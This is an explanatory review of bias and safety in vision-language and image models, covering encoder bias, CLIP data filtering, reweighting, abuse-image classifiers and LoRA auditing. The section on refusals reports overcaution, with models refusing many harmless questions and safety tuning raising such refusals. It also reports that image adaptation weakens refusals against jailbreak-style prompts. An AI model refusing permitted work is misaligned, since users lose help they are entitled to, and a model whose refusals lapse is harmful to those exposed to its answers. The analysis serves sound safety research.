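### How much ten encoders can show

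With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would matter a good deal in practice, a study of this size would detect it a little under 30% of the time. Using all 29 encoders would have raised that to nearly 80%, but it would also have mixed good encoders with poor ones. A measured correlation of 0.2 from ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.75.

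Together, the 28 weak results are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If every true correlation were 0.5, about eight of the 28 tests should have passed, but none did. The tests are far from independent because they reuse the same ten models, but this is still some evidence against a broad, moderately strong relationship. The correlation of 0.61 is hardly evidence for one, because 28 independent tests of unrelated measures would produce at least one p-value of 0.06 or lower about 80% of the time.

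Unstable measurements could also hide a real relationship. Ramos and colleagues grouped the pictures in one test set by subject and measured the gender bias of all 29 encoders on each group. Encoders' ranks on the full set correlated moderately with their ranks on watermarked photos (0.59). For sports, music, walking and guitars, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.29. The encoder with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest gender bias on pictures with guitars.

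Many of the 28 tests measured the encoder on one set of pictures and the finished model on another. If an encoder's rank depends this much on the pictures, those tests could easily miss a bias that carried over completely.

### A bias that all ten encoders share

A larger study with the same design would still miss the most worrying case, in which every encoder passes on the same bias. Suppose all ten encoders make their finished models 20 percentage points more likely to call a woman in a white coat a nurse than a man in the same coat. Because the encoders don't differ, the study would find no correlation between their bias and that of the finished models, even though every finished model has inherited it.

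This case is quite likely, because all ten encoders were trained on LAION's pairs. The correlations measure only whether a slightly more biased encoder gives a slightly more biased language model, so they don't show what would happen if a developer replaced all ten with an encoder without that bias.

Ramos and colleagues attribute their weak correlations to convergence, meaning that all the connectors end up giving the frozen language model similar vectors. For each model, they listed the cosine similarity of each pair of pictures in a set. They then computed the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of models. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the connectors, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

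The scores are hard to interpret because cosine similarities between photos are mostly positive. Two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even if they disagree about which pictures are alike. If each list has average m and standard deviation s, and the two are otherwise unrelated, the score is

m² / (m² + s²)

To take invented values, if each list had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.13, two unrelated encoders would score 0.94. If the connectors then moved all the vectors closer together, raising the average to 0.8 and lowering the standard deviation to 0.06, the score would be 0.994 even though the models agreed no more than before. Real encoders surely agree to some extent, and the convergence may well be real, since the connectors had the same training data and target. But the rise from 0.940 to 0.994 is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Subtracting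 each list's average before comparing them would remove the problem.

Even if the models did converge, they could have converged on a stereotype that the encoders shared or that Phi-3 had learned from text. The paper's conclusion that an encoder's bias is "largely irrelevant" is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. The abstract of the version that Ramos and colleagues published at a computer vision workshop in October 2025 more cautiously reports a lack of consistent trends.

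A stronger test would use encoders of similar accuracy trained on clearly different data. Such encoders probably exist, since the models that Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared were trained on many datasets. If the finished models built on these encoders still had the same bias, the case for convergence would be much stronger.

### Image search, with no language model in between

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues studied what happens when a product uses an encoder directly, as image search and LAION's CLIP filter do. They tested two of OpenAI's CLIP models and BLIP-2, using portraits from the Chicago Face Database. They added blends of faces from the same group to get 1,000 pictures for each of six groups.

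One of their tests takes the pictures of Black women and works as follows.

1. For each picture, compute how much closer it is to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones, each in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy." The formula is the same d that measures whether "florist" leans towards women.
2. Have the model retrieve the 500 closest sentences from a set covering about 20,000 words.
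3. Average the ratings that people have given those words for how pleasant they are.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the scores from steps 1 and 3 across the 1,000 pictures.

Across 114 such analyses, which also covered text-to-image searches, the correlation averaged 0.83. On a standardised scale, the encoders' associations were most negative for Black women, at −1.43, followed by Black men, at −1.31. They were about 0.45 for White men and women, and 1.21 for Asian women.

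A correlation of 0.83 is less surprising than it sounds, because both scores come from the same similarities. A picture that is closer to "happy" than to "rude" will nearly always retrieve pleasant words. The team anticipates this objection and replies that the correlation varies by group. In BLIP-2, when the search used phrases about a group to find pictures, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. That variation is interesting, but it doesn't make the average much more informative.

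The control test, which used ordinary pleasant and unpleasant pictures and words and no social groups, is more useful. Its correlation averaged 0.86. A search engine built on one of these encoders would therefore reproduce the encoder's associations about people roughly as faithfully as its other associations.

The correlation was somewhat higher for the larger CLIP model than for the smaller one, for example 0.88 compared with 0.78 for pictures of White women. The team warns that bias may carry over more strongly as models grow, but more models would have to be tested to establish a trend, since this comparison covers only two sizes of CLIP.

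None of this contradicts Ramos and colleagues, because Ghate and colleagues compared pictures within one model, without further training or a language model to choose the words. They suggest that fine-tuning can add new associations, which may be why earlier studies of fine-tuned models found weaker links.

### Social bias in finished assistants

Whatever its source, social bias is easy to find in finished models. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tests 22 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. The researchers used 5,000 pictures of adults and left out those that hinted at a job. They asked each model whether the person in the picture had a trait such as arrogance, or a skill such as working under pressure. The pictures couldn't show any of this, and the model could always answer "unsure".

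In every model, the average probability of "yes" differed between pictures of men and of women by a statistically significant amount on more than 65% of the 20 personality traits. In the two worst models, it differed on 95%. One model that had been trained further on human feedback still showed a difference on 90% of traits. The models chose "unsure" for only 9% to 31% of questions, depending on the model series.

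These percentages measure how many traits show a gender difference, not how large the differences are. If a model's probability of "yes" typically varies by 15 points from picture to picture, then with 500 pictures of each gender, a difference of about 3 points between the averages for men and women would count as bias under the paper's strict test. A model could therefore show bias on 95% of traits and still treat men and women almost alike in ordinary use.

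The direction of the bias is more informative. The models linked "moody", "arrogant" and "stubborn" with men, and most of the skills with women. This fits LAION-400M, where negative captions are more common beside pictures of men, but a language model could also have learned the same pattern from text alone, such as novels and news stories.

Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VIGNETTE*, made more than 30 million test images by placing generated pictures of people side by side. They asked three models questions such as which of two people was struggling with an activity. The models tended to choose people who looked old, disabled, Middle Eastern or Native American, and rarely chose athletic ones. The choice also depended on the pairing. For example, the models were more likely to choose Vietnamese and Indian people as the ones struggling when they appeared beside Westerners.

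The models did not always favour powerful groups. They sometimes rated dominant groups low on morality or sociability and minorities high on ability. They also portrayed attractive people as strugglers.

Two features of the design probably exaggerate the bias. In the questions about struggling, the model had to pick one of the two people, so even a slight preference could decide every answer. The pictures also came from an image generator, which may have its own stereotypes. If it draws an old person at a computer with a puzzled face, a model that picks that person as the one struggling is describing the picture correctly. Raj and colleagues had people check a tenth of the images for the right identity and activity, and for other ambiguous features, but subtle differences in expression could still have been missed.

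A model that answers a direct question carefully may still show bias in an ordinary task. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines direct questions with indirect tests. In the indirect tests, models describe the people in pictures and draft a personal information form with 20 attributes, and the researchers look for differences between groups and for attributes that tend to go together. The study covers GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and open models, all now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

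Tests like these measure only the finished model as a whole, so they cannot show whether a bias came from the encoder, the connector's training data or the language model. The language model alone can cause errors about pictures. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model follows familiar wording instead of what the picture shows, and traces them to statistical patterns in the language model. The study tests word completion rather than judgements about people, but a language model trained on a lot of text about female nurses could easily describe a nurse in a blurred photo as a woman, whatever the encoder had learned.

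### Refusals weaken even when the added data is clean

Training a language model to accept images can also change how it responds to harmful requests, which developers usually train their models to refuse. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether models still refuse these requests after that training.

The researchers started with Llama 2 Chat, a text model with 7 billion parameters and extensive safety training, and attached an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. They first trained only the connector between the two, then the connector and the language model together. They used the captions and instructions from LLaVA, an early open multimodal model, after removing every example whose text failed a safety classifier or whose image an NSFW detector flagged.

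The table shows results for the original model, the adapted one, and two versions also trained on safety examples. The last column is the average accuracy on three tests about images.

| Model | Harmful answers, text only | Harmful answers, with images | Harmless questions refused | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| Adapted to images | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
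| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Safety examples added afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

Training the model to accept images made harmful answers to text prompts about five times as common. Most of those prompts came from a set designed to get past refusals. On the other text test, the rate of harmful answers rose about fourfold, from 6.5% to 26.2%. The model's other abilities hardly changed, and its average on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%.

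The original model was also far too cautious. It refused 68% of harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program, while the adapted model refused only 19.6%. Part of the apparent loss of safety is therefore a general drop in refusals, some of which improved the model. But that can't fully explain the loss, because with Vicuna, another language model, harmful answers rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while refusals of harmless questions fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%.

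The Vicuna result may not involve clean data, though. Its four scores are identical to those Lee and colleagues give for the public LLaVA-1.5 model, which has the same design, so the two entries may well describe the same model. LLaVA-1.5's developers trained it without Lee and colleagues' filter. The Vicuna result is still evidence that adaptation weakens refusals, but the evidence that this happens with clean data comes mainly from the Llama 2 model.

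Lee and colleagues conclude that refusals weaken because of the adaptation process itself, not just the quality of the training data. Their results support the slightly narrower claim that refusals can weaken without any obviously harmful examples. They don't report a matching Llama 2 model trained on the unfiltered data, so their results don't show whether harmful examples weaken refusals further. But their explanation fits earlier work they cite, in which ordinary fine-tuning weakened the refusals of text models. If the explanation is right, a developer who removed every harmful pair from LAION-400M would still have to restore the model's refusals after adapting it.

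The team also looked for where the language model had changed. Earlier researchers identified layers 6 to 14 as important for refusing harmful requests. When the original and adapted models processed the same harmful questions, their activations in those layers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Freezing these layers during training reduced harmful answers to text prompts from 58.6% to 41.3% in this comparison, with no loss on the image tests. Freezing earlier or later layers did not help. Changes in layers 6 to 14 seem to account for some of the increase in harmful answers, but 41.3% is still about four times the original model's rate.

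This loss of refusals depends on training the language model. Ramos and colleagues kept the language model in their models frozen, so its answers to prompts without images would be the same as before. Freezing doesn't guarantee refusals for prompts with images, because the original safety training covered only text. Many developers now train all the parts together, as with LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and their models could lose refusals on prompts with or without images.

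The team also tested four public models besides its own, including Phi-3-Vision and MiniCPM-V 2.6, and each of the four gave harmful answers to more than half of the text prompts. Without scores for the original language models, it is unclear how much of this came from training them to accept images.

Safety examples can restore the refusals, but the result depends on when they are added. Mixing them into the image training nearly eliminated harmful answers to prompts with images but did little for text prompts. Adding them afterwards fixed both, but the model again refused most harmless questions. Its average on the image tests also fell by 22 points, almost entirely because one test dropped from 61.2% to 2.0%. The other two fell by only 3 to 5 points, so the model may have stopped answering one type of question rather than lost its ability to understand pictures.

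Newer models show a similar trade-off to different degrees. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that its safety training raised refusals of harmless requests from 15.3% to 24.7%. It also cites a test in which the safety examples used by Lee and colleagues raised such refusals from 21% to 95% in a version of the Qwen3-VL model.

### Comparing words and comparing models

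The data predict an encoder's bias fairly well, but an encoder's bias seems to predict little about the finished model. These findings appear to conflict partly because Girrbach and colleagues compared words within one encoder, while Ramos and colleagues compared whole encoders to see whether the more biased ones produced more biased language models.

An invented example with three encoders shows how both results could be true. The encoder scores are values of d. Each finished model's score is how many percentage points more often it links the word with a woman than with a man.

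| Model | Encoder: florist | Encoder: teacher | Encoder: plumber | Finished: florist | Finished: teacher | Finished: plumber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 19 | 8 | −21 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 20 | 7 | −18 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.9 | 21 | 9 | −20 |

In each row, the finished model closely follows its encoder, and both link "florist" most with women and "plumber" most with men. But by the average absolute value of the three scores, B has the most biased encoder and the least biased finished model, while C has the reverse. A study that compared only these averages would find no bias transfer, and could even find an inverse relationship, although all three finished models share their encoders' stereotypes.

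The example doesn't show whether the encoder caused the finished model's bias. The language model was also trained on text about florists and plumbers, and could produce the same pattern by itself. A researcher could test this by scoring the gender associations of the same few hundred words in the encoder, in the language model without pictures, and in the finished model. The most useful words would be those for which the encoder and the language model differ. Suppose "dancer" is associated with women in the encoder but is neutral in the language model. If the finished model also links "dancer" with women, and stops doing so when the researcher swaps in an encoder without that association, the bias came through the encoder.

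Even that test would cover only problems that reach the language model through the encoder. A model that learns to write captions, as Kosmos-1 did, can also learn associations directly from the captions. The evidence for this direct route is stronger, because Hirota and colleagues changed a captioning model's gender gap by changing only its training captions. Freezing the language model, as Ramos and colleagues did, rules out this route.

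## What filtering, rebalancing and safety tuning achieve

Deduplication, recaptioning and the hash matching behind Re-LAION-5B each target one kind of problem. Developers can also address problems more broadly by filtering pairs on a model's score, changing how much each pair counts in training, or adjusting an encoder after training. The models that score the data usually learned from web data too, so remedies that rely on them can introduce new skews.

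### Whose pictures a CLIP filter drops

LAION did not publish the pairs that its CLIP filter rejected, so outsiders can't compare LAION-400M before and after filtering. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) instead used CommonPool, a similar collection that includes pairs however well the image and caption match. They scored 12.8 million of its pairs with the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP and kept the top-scoring 30%. The same rule was a key step in making DataComp-1B.

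The team then compared pass rates for different kinds of pair. Some rates below come from smaller samples, and those marked "about" were calculated from other figures in the paper.

| Kind of pair | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30% |
| Caption contains "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Caption in English | 48% |
| Caption in another language | about 20% |
| One face, labelled male | about 29% |
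| One face, labelled female | about 25% |
| From a website with pornographic or extreme content | 25% |
| Sexually explicit caption | 5% |

CLIP filtering raised the share of English captions from 35.5% to about 57%, presumably because CLIP learned from English captions and is bad at judging matches in languages such as Korean. Pairs from Western country domains also passed more often. Among English captions alone, the gap between countries was smaller and sometimes absent, so much of the preference for Western domains seems to come from language. Kakao Brain's rule that every caption must be in English has a similar but stronger effect.

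For gender, the team used Amazon's face-analysis service, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. It labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before the filter, and 63.9% more after it. That sounds like a big change, but men's share of the faces rose only from 59% to 62%. The arithmetic is

(men / women) after = (men / women) before × (pass rate for men / pass rate for women)

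or 1.421 × 1.153 = 1.64. The same formula applies to single words, where the effect could matter more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that captions with "career" pass 40% of the time beside men and 30% of the time beside women. A collection in which the word was perfectly balanced would come out of the filter 57% male. Hong and colleagues did find that "career" and "technology" passed more often in captions that mentioned men, and "queen" and "girl" in captions that mentioned women.

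The team calls this pattern "exclusion amplification": groups that start with fewer pictures lose a larger share of them. The pattern fits language, and it fits gender and age fairly well, since women over 20 passed less often than men of the same age while girls passed more often than boys. It doesn't fit race. When the team sorted faces by their similarity to labelled portraits, the Black group had the highest pass rate, followed by the Latino, White and Asian groups, although two thirds of the faces were in the White group.

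CLIP filtering removed image-caption pairs more often when the caption contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" than when it contained other identity words. A simple explanation is that a photo rarely shows whether someone is bisexual, so an accurate caption can get a low similarity score. CLIP was not trained to detect toxicity, so perceived toxicity is unlikely to explain the low scores.

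Hong and colleagues acknowledge that unequal pass rates don't prove CLIP is biased. If websites from one country write better alt text, even a perfect filter would keep more of their pairs. To distinguish bias from differences in alt text quality, researchers would need a sample of pairs that people had already judged to be good matches. If pass rates still differed between groups within that sample, the filter would be the cause.

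Developers use the filter because it improves results on standard tests. DataComp reports its best baseline results with the filter, on measures including ImageNet accuracy. Hong and colleagues object that this defines quality as whatever helps on ImageNet. They also found that the filter favours stock-photo websites, whose pass rate was about 20 percentage points higher than that of the next category of site.

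The CLIP filter is an unreliable safety measure, though a little better than the paper suggests. CommonPool's creators had already run toxicity filters, but Hong and colleagues still found 211 sexually explicit captions in a sample of about 400,000 pairs. CLIP removed 200 of them. Hong and colleagues estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions would pass the filter in the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs. Pairs from pornographic and extreme websites passed at nearly the average rate, and they estimate that about 33 million of these would remain.

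### Removing sexual images also removes women

Hardly anyone has published how filtering out sexual images affects the rest of a collection. OpenAI is an exception. In 2022 it described how it had filtered the hundreds of millions of captioned images used to train its image generator, DALL·E 2. It trained one classifier for sexual images and one for graphic violence, starting from a few hundred examples of each. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images because it considered adding data later easier than removing what a model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed did not break OpenAI's rules.

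To test the filters, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But it generated almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered model had generated more men than women.

Part of the reason was visible in the captions, where the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexual contexts more often, and that its classifiers might also be biased. If the two words had been equally common before, those cuts would leave a split of 48 to 52, which seems too small a difference to turn a majority of male chief executives into nearly all of them. Either the filters removed pictures of female executives at a higher rate than pictures of women in general, or the generator exaggerates small differences.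 OpenAI didn't publish counts that would settle this.

OpenAI corrected the shift by giving more weight to the remaining images that resembled the removed ones. Suppose a collection is half cat images and half dog images, and a filter removes half of the cat images and three quarters of the dog images. Two thirds of the remaining images then show cats. Counting each remaining dog image twice in the loss restores the balance.

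Real data have no such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, with equal numbers from both. Each surviving image then got the weight

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The classifier has to be fairly crude, because a perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule and give every image that passed the filter the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model.

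The weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within 1% of their original values, and the retrained generator behaved much more like the unfiltered one. This is a good result for little effort, but it only restores the bias that was there before the filter, since the unfiltered model also tended to depict executives as men.

A year later, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for particular kinds of image, such as graphic sexualisation. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. People in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be White, female and young unless the prompt specified otherwise. OpenAI says DALL·E 2 had similar defaults, so the looser filters may not have caused them.

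Kakao Brain's description of COYO-700M lists two classifiers for sexual images but no reweighting. The filtering probably removed more pictures of women than of men, and encoders trained on the collection would inherit that skew.

Filters can also miss images that are only partly sexual. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 describes a classifier for the model's output, built on a frozen CLIP encoder. An early version caught only one of 64 hard test images, many of which had a small offensive area. Tuning and cleaner labels raised that to 31. The team then trained the classifier on harmless images with sexual images pasted over a fifth of their area, and on harmless images with other harmless images pasted in, so that it wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. That version caught 41, and checking three overlapping crops instead of only the centre raised the total to 50. Over the same changes,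 false alarms on a separate test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. A dataset filter that shrinks or crops each image once is likely to miss the same kinds of images as the early version.

### Abuse images that are on no list

Hash matching finds only child-abuse images that a child-protection organisation has already recorded. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier meant to recognise unrecorded ones, including AI-generated images, and offered it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI developed it with NCMEC, which holds images from past cases.

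OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images.

That precision wouldn't carry over to a web collection, where abuse images are far rarer. LAION-400M might have had about 160 known abuse images, based on the rate of matches in LAION-5B. Suppose the classifier caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000. It would flag 144 abuse images and about 41,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged image in 290 would show abuse.

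Deleting 41,000 harmless pairs would hardly matter when cleaning a collection of 413 million. Getting access to the classifier is a bigger obstacle. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, explains in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that approved organisations must have a way to review what the classifier flags and report it to NCMEC. A company with trained reviewers can do that, but a volunteer group would struggle with 41,000 flags and would first have to download the images.

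The classifier's errors also differ by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, cite a table in OpenAI's documentation showing that it caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other groups. It missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as images of children in other groups. Their images would therefore be the most likely to remain in a dataset filtered this way.

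Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap. No other developer of such classifiers publishes comparable figures, so rival classifiers could be better or worse. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that the result applies to children in general only if the test images are typical, and that US racial categories describe people's appearance poorly.

### Balancing who appears, and beside which words

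OpenAI's reweighting tried to restore the original mix, while rebalancing tries to improve on it. *CLIP The Bias* introduces an algorithm called Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), which targets both representation bias, where one group appears more often than another, and association bias, where a group appears more often beside a particular concept.

Write s = 1 if a picture shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, and y = 1 if the caption contains "engineer" and 0 if it doesn't. Balanced representation means that the average of s is 0.5. No association means that the covariance is zero:

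mean(s × y) − mean(s) × mean(y) = 0

An invented collection of 1,000 pictures shows why the second condition is harder to meet. The table counts pictures by their total weight.

| Weighting | Men | Women | Men with "engineer" | Women with "engineer" | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 100 | 10 | −0.034 |
| Every woman counts 1.5 times | 600 | 600 | 100 | 15 | −0.035 |
| Women with "engineer" count 10 times, other women 1.28 times | 600 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

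Giving every picture of a woman the same extra weight increases the representation of women but doesn't change the association between engineers and men. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of male engineers and ten of female engineers. To remove the association by reweighting, a developer would have to give each picture of a female engineer ten times the weight. The encoder would then see the same ten women repeatedly, and might memorise them instead of learning that engineers can be women. The developer could instead remove 90 pictures of male engineers, but would lose most of what the collection has on engineering. This example covers only one word, and a web collection contains many thousands.

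This fits the paper's finding that associations are harder to reduce. Balancing tended to improve classification accuracy but could hurt accuracy in retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture. One possible reason is that stereotypes help with guessing. If most captions about surfers mention men, an encoder that has learned this pattern will more often pick the right caption for a distant figure on a wave.

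Better data and a better encoder seem to offset the performance lost to balancing. With filtered data and the SigLIP-B/16 encoder, balancing raised ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 77.5%, and the share of COCO photos with a correct caption among the model's top five choices from 86% to 87%. These gains are too small to be a reason to balance a collection, but they remove the objection that balancing lowers performance.

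Rebalancing requires labels for the people in the images. The labels from Girrbach and colleagues now make it possible to balance LAION-400M by perceived gender. Their race labels agree much less well with human judgement, so balancing on them would leave part of the skew in place.

### Redirecting unsafe images in a trained encoder

A developer who already has an encoder may prefer to fine-tune it rather than train another. LAION gave its images NSFW scores and Kakao Brain ran two classifiers over its candidates, so Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) overstate the difficulty in *SafeR-CLIP* when they argue that filtering a collection as large as LAION-5B before training is computationally infeasible. Retraining the encoder afterwards takes more computation than the filtering, and fine-tuning avoids it.

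The method they build on, Safe-CLIP, fine-tunes CLIP on sets that each contain a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe image and caption made to resemble them. One part of the loss pulls the vectors of the unsafe image and caption towards those of the safe ones. Another keeps the safe items' vectors near their original positions. The fine-tuned model retrieves less unsafe material, but its zero-shot accuracy (on tasks it had no specific training for) drops by about 22%.

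Yousaf and colleagues trace part of this loss to two flaws in Safe-CLIP. Some of its pairings of unsafe and safe captions make little sense. For example, one pairs "A deadly looking gun on a table next to a child" with a caption about a cake and some fruit. Safe-CLIP also uses the ordinary contrastive loss, which treats every other safe caption in the batch as wrong, even one that would suit the image better.

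SafeR-CLIP first searches the safe captions for the one closest in meaning to each unsafe caption. For the gun and the child, it finds a child sitting at a table with food. Then it compares only two similarities. Write a for the similarity between the unsafe image and its own unsafe caption, and b for its similarity to the safe caption. The loss is

log(1 + exp(a − b))

If a is 0.30 and b is 0.15, the loss is 0.77. If training swaps the two values, the loss falls to 0.62. The formula includes no other captions, so it doesn't push the encoder away from a third caption that is also suitable. The same loss applies to captions with the roles swapped. Training starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones.

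Yousaf and colleagues report that this recovers up to 8.0% in zero-shot accuracy over earlier methods, with comparable safety. If the 22% and the 8.0% are on the same scale, well over half of the loss remains even in the best case, which is a lot for an encoder meant for general use.

Safety tuning can also make a language model misdescribe harmful images. An encoder tuned this way is meant to give a picture of a gun beside a child nearly the same vector as a picture of a child having lunch, so a language model that receives the vector may describe a child having lunch instead of the gun. The tuning removes the encoder's ability to recognize harmful content for legitimate uses as well as for misuse. This is tolerable in an image search for schools, but dangerous in a moderation tool or an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

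### Would some toxic data help?

Li, Chen and colleagues prefer to keep such knowledge and control it. They tested this approach in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training copies of OLMo-1B, an open text model, on mixtures of C4, a cleaned web collection, and 0 to 25% posts from the forum 4chan.

They first trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the models' activations, and these worked better in models trained on more 4chan text. They then steered each model by shifting its activations away from the toxic direction as it generated text, and measured the toxicity of its answers to two standard sets of prompts. Without steering, the models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. With steering, models whose training data was about a tenth 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on clean text alone, and lost less of their general ability.

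The experiment is a fair test of the idea for text models of this size, because the researchers controlled the training data. The idea is harder to apply to LAION-400M. Only about 0.35% of the images in LAION's sample were NSFW, and a classifier judged about 0.3% of the captions hateful. The best mixture for the text models probably contained far more toxic material, though the proportions aren't directly comparable because not every 4chan post is toxic. Image encoders may not need extra toxic data anyway. OpenAI's classifier for DALL·E 3 worked well with a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, which suggests that CLIP already represents sexual content fairly distinctly.

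The uneven spread of pornography in LAION-400M is a stronger reason for doubt. Extra toxic text helps because it gives toxicity a direction separate from other concepts. But LAION's tagger and a list of sexual terms both flagged 17.6% of the pairs with "Latina" in the caption. More data like that would probably bring the directions for "Latina" and pornography closer together, so steering away from one would also steer away from the other. Keeping adult images for the sake of control would at least require balancing them across groups and adding many more ordinary pictures with "Latina" in the caption.

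### Auditing the model instead of the data

Outsiders can't filter or rebalance a dataset that a company keeps secret, but they may be able to examine the model trained on it. They can test for most faults by prompting the model and reading its answers. They can't test for abuse images this way, because generating them is illegal in the United States and many other countries, whatever the purpose.

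Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed a method called Gaussian probing to get round this for image generators. They studied LoRAs, small sets of weight changes that specialise a generator in a style or subject. People share LoRAs on websites such as CivitAI, and offenders use them to make generators produce abuse images, sometimes of a particular child.

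1. Add the LoRA to its generator and feed in random noise, which is what a generator normally starts from.
2. Record the activations in chosen layers while the generator processes the noise, without turning the result into an image.
3. Average the activations over the processing steps and over many samples of noise.
4. Give the average to a simple classifier, trained on LoRAs whose purpose is known.

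In its simplest form, with m samples of noise and T steps, the average is

Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H(j, t)

where H(j, t) is the list of activations for noise sample j at step t. The method needs no prompts, so the auditor doesn't have to guess what an offender would type.

Authorised organisations gave the team access to LoRAs specialised for generating abuse images, but not to the images used to train them. The method detected all 18 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1-dev. A perfect score on 18 examples is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 81%, and a perfect score on 74 is compatible with a rate as low as 95%.

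The method also wrongly flagged 4.21% of ordinary LoRAs for FLUX.1-dev, against less than 1% for the other two generators. At that rate, every 100,000 harmless uploads would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and CivitAI has reported hundreds of thousands of new LoRAs in one month. A website would therefore need a second check before it removed anything. The FLUX.1-dev test used only 4 noise samples, compared with 512 for the others, and using more might reduce the errors.

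Classifying the weights directly is easier, but an offender can make it less accurate by rescaling them. The team tested this on adult and ordinary LoRAs for SDXL by rescaling every layer's changes to the same size. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adult LoRA scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Rescaling lowered it from 0.920 to 0.832 for a classifier that used the weights, while Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. The weight classifier had relied partly on differences in training settings between adult and ordinary LoRAs.

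*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a weight-based method that should resist this trick. It takes the main direction of each layer's change, the leading singular vector, and joins these directions into one list. Rescaling a matrix changes its magnitude but not its directions. The method needs neither noise nor a graphics card, and the paper reports that it can identify the subject a LoRA was trained on.

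WebWire's press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes Gaussian probing as a way to test with 100% accuracy whether a model can produce abuse images. But Suriyakumar and colleagues don't claim near-perfect detection in real use. Their method targets only LoRAs trained directly on such images, so it could miss a harmful ability that arises from combining two LoRAs.

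Comparing LoRAs also can't show what a generator learned from LAION-5B. The LoRAs all share the same generator, so anything it had already learned affects them all alike.

No published work cited in these papers adapts the method to image encoders or language models, and random noise is not a natural input for either. A child-protection organisation could instead run images it lawfully holds through an encoder and check how well the vectors separate them from other pictures. Good separation would show that the encoder can recognise abuse, but it might do so by combining what it learned about children and about sex. To show that abuse images in the training data made a difference, the auditor would need a second encoder trained without them, as in the memorisation test by Jayaraman and colleagues. Re-LAION-5B makes such a pair of encoders possible, but only 2,236 known links were removed out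 of 5.85 billion entries, so the difference would probably be too small to measure.
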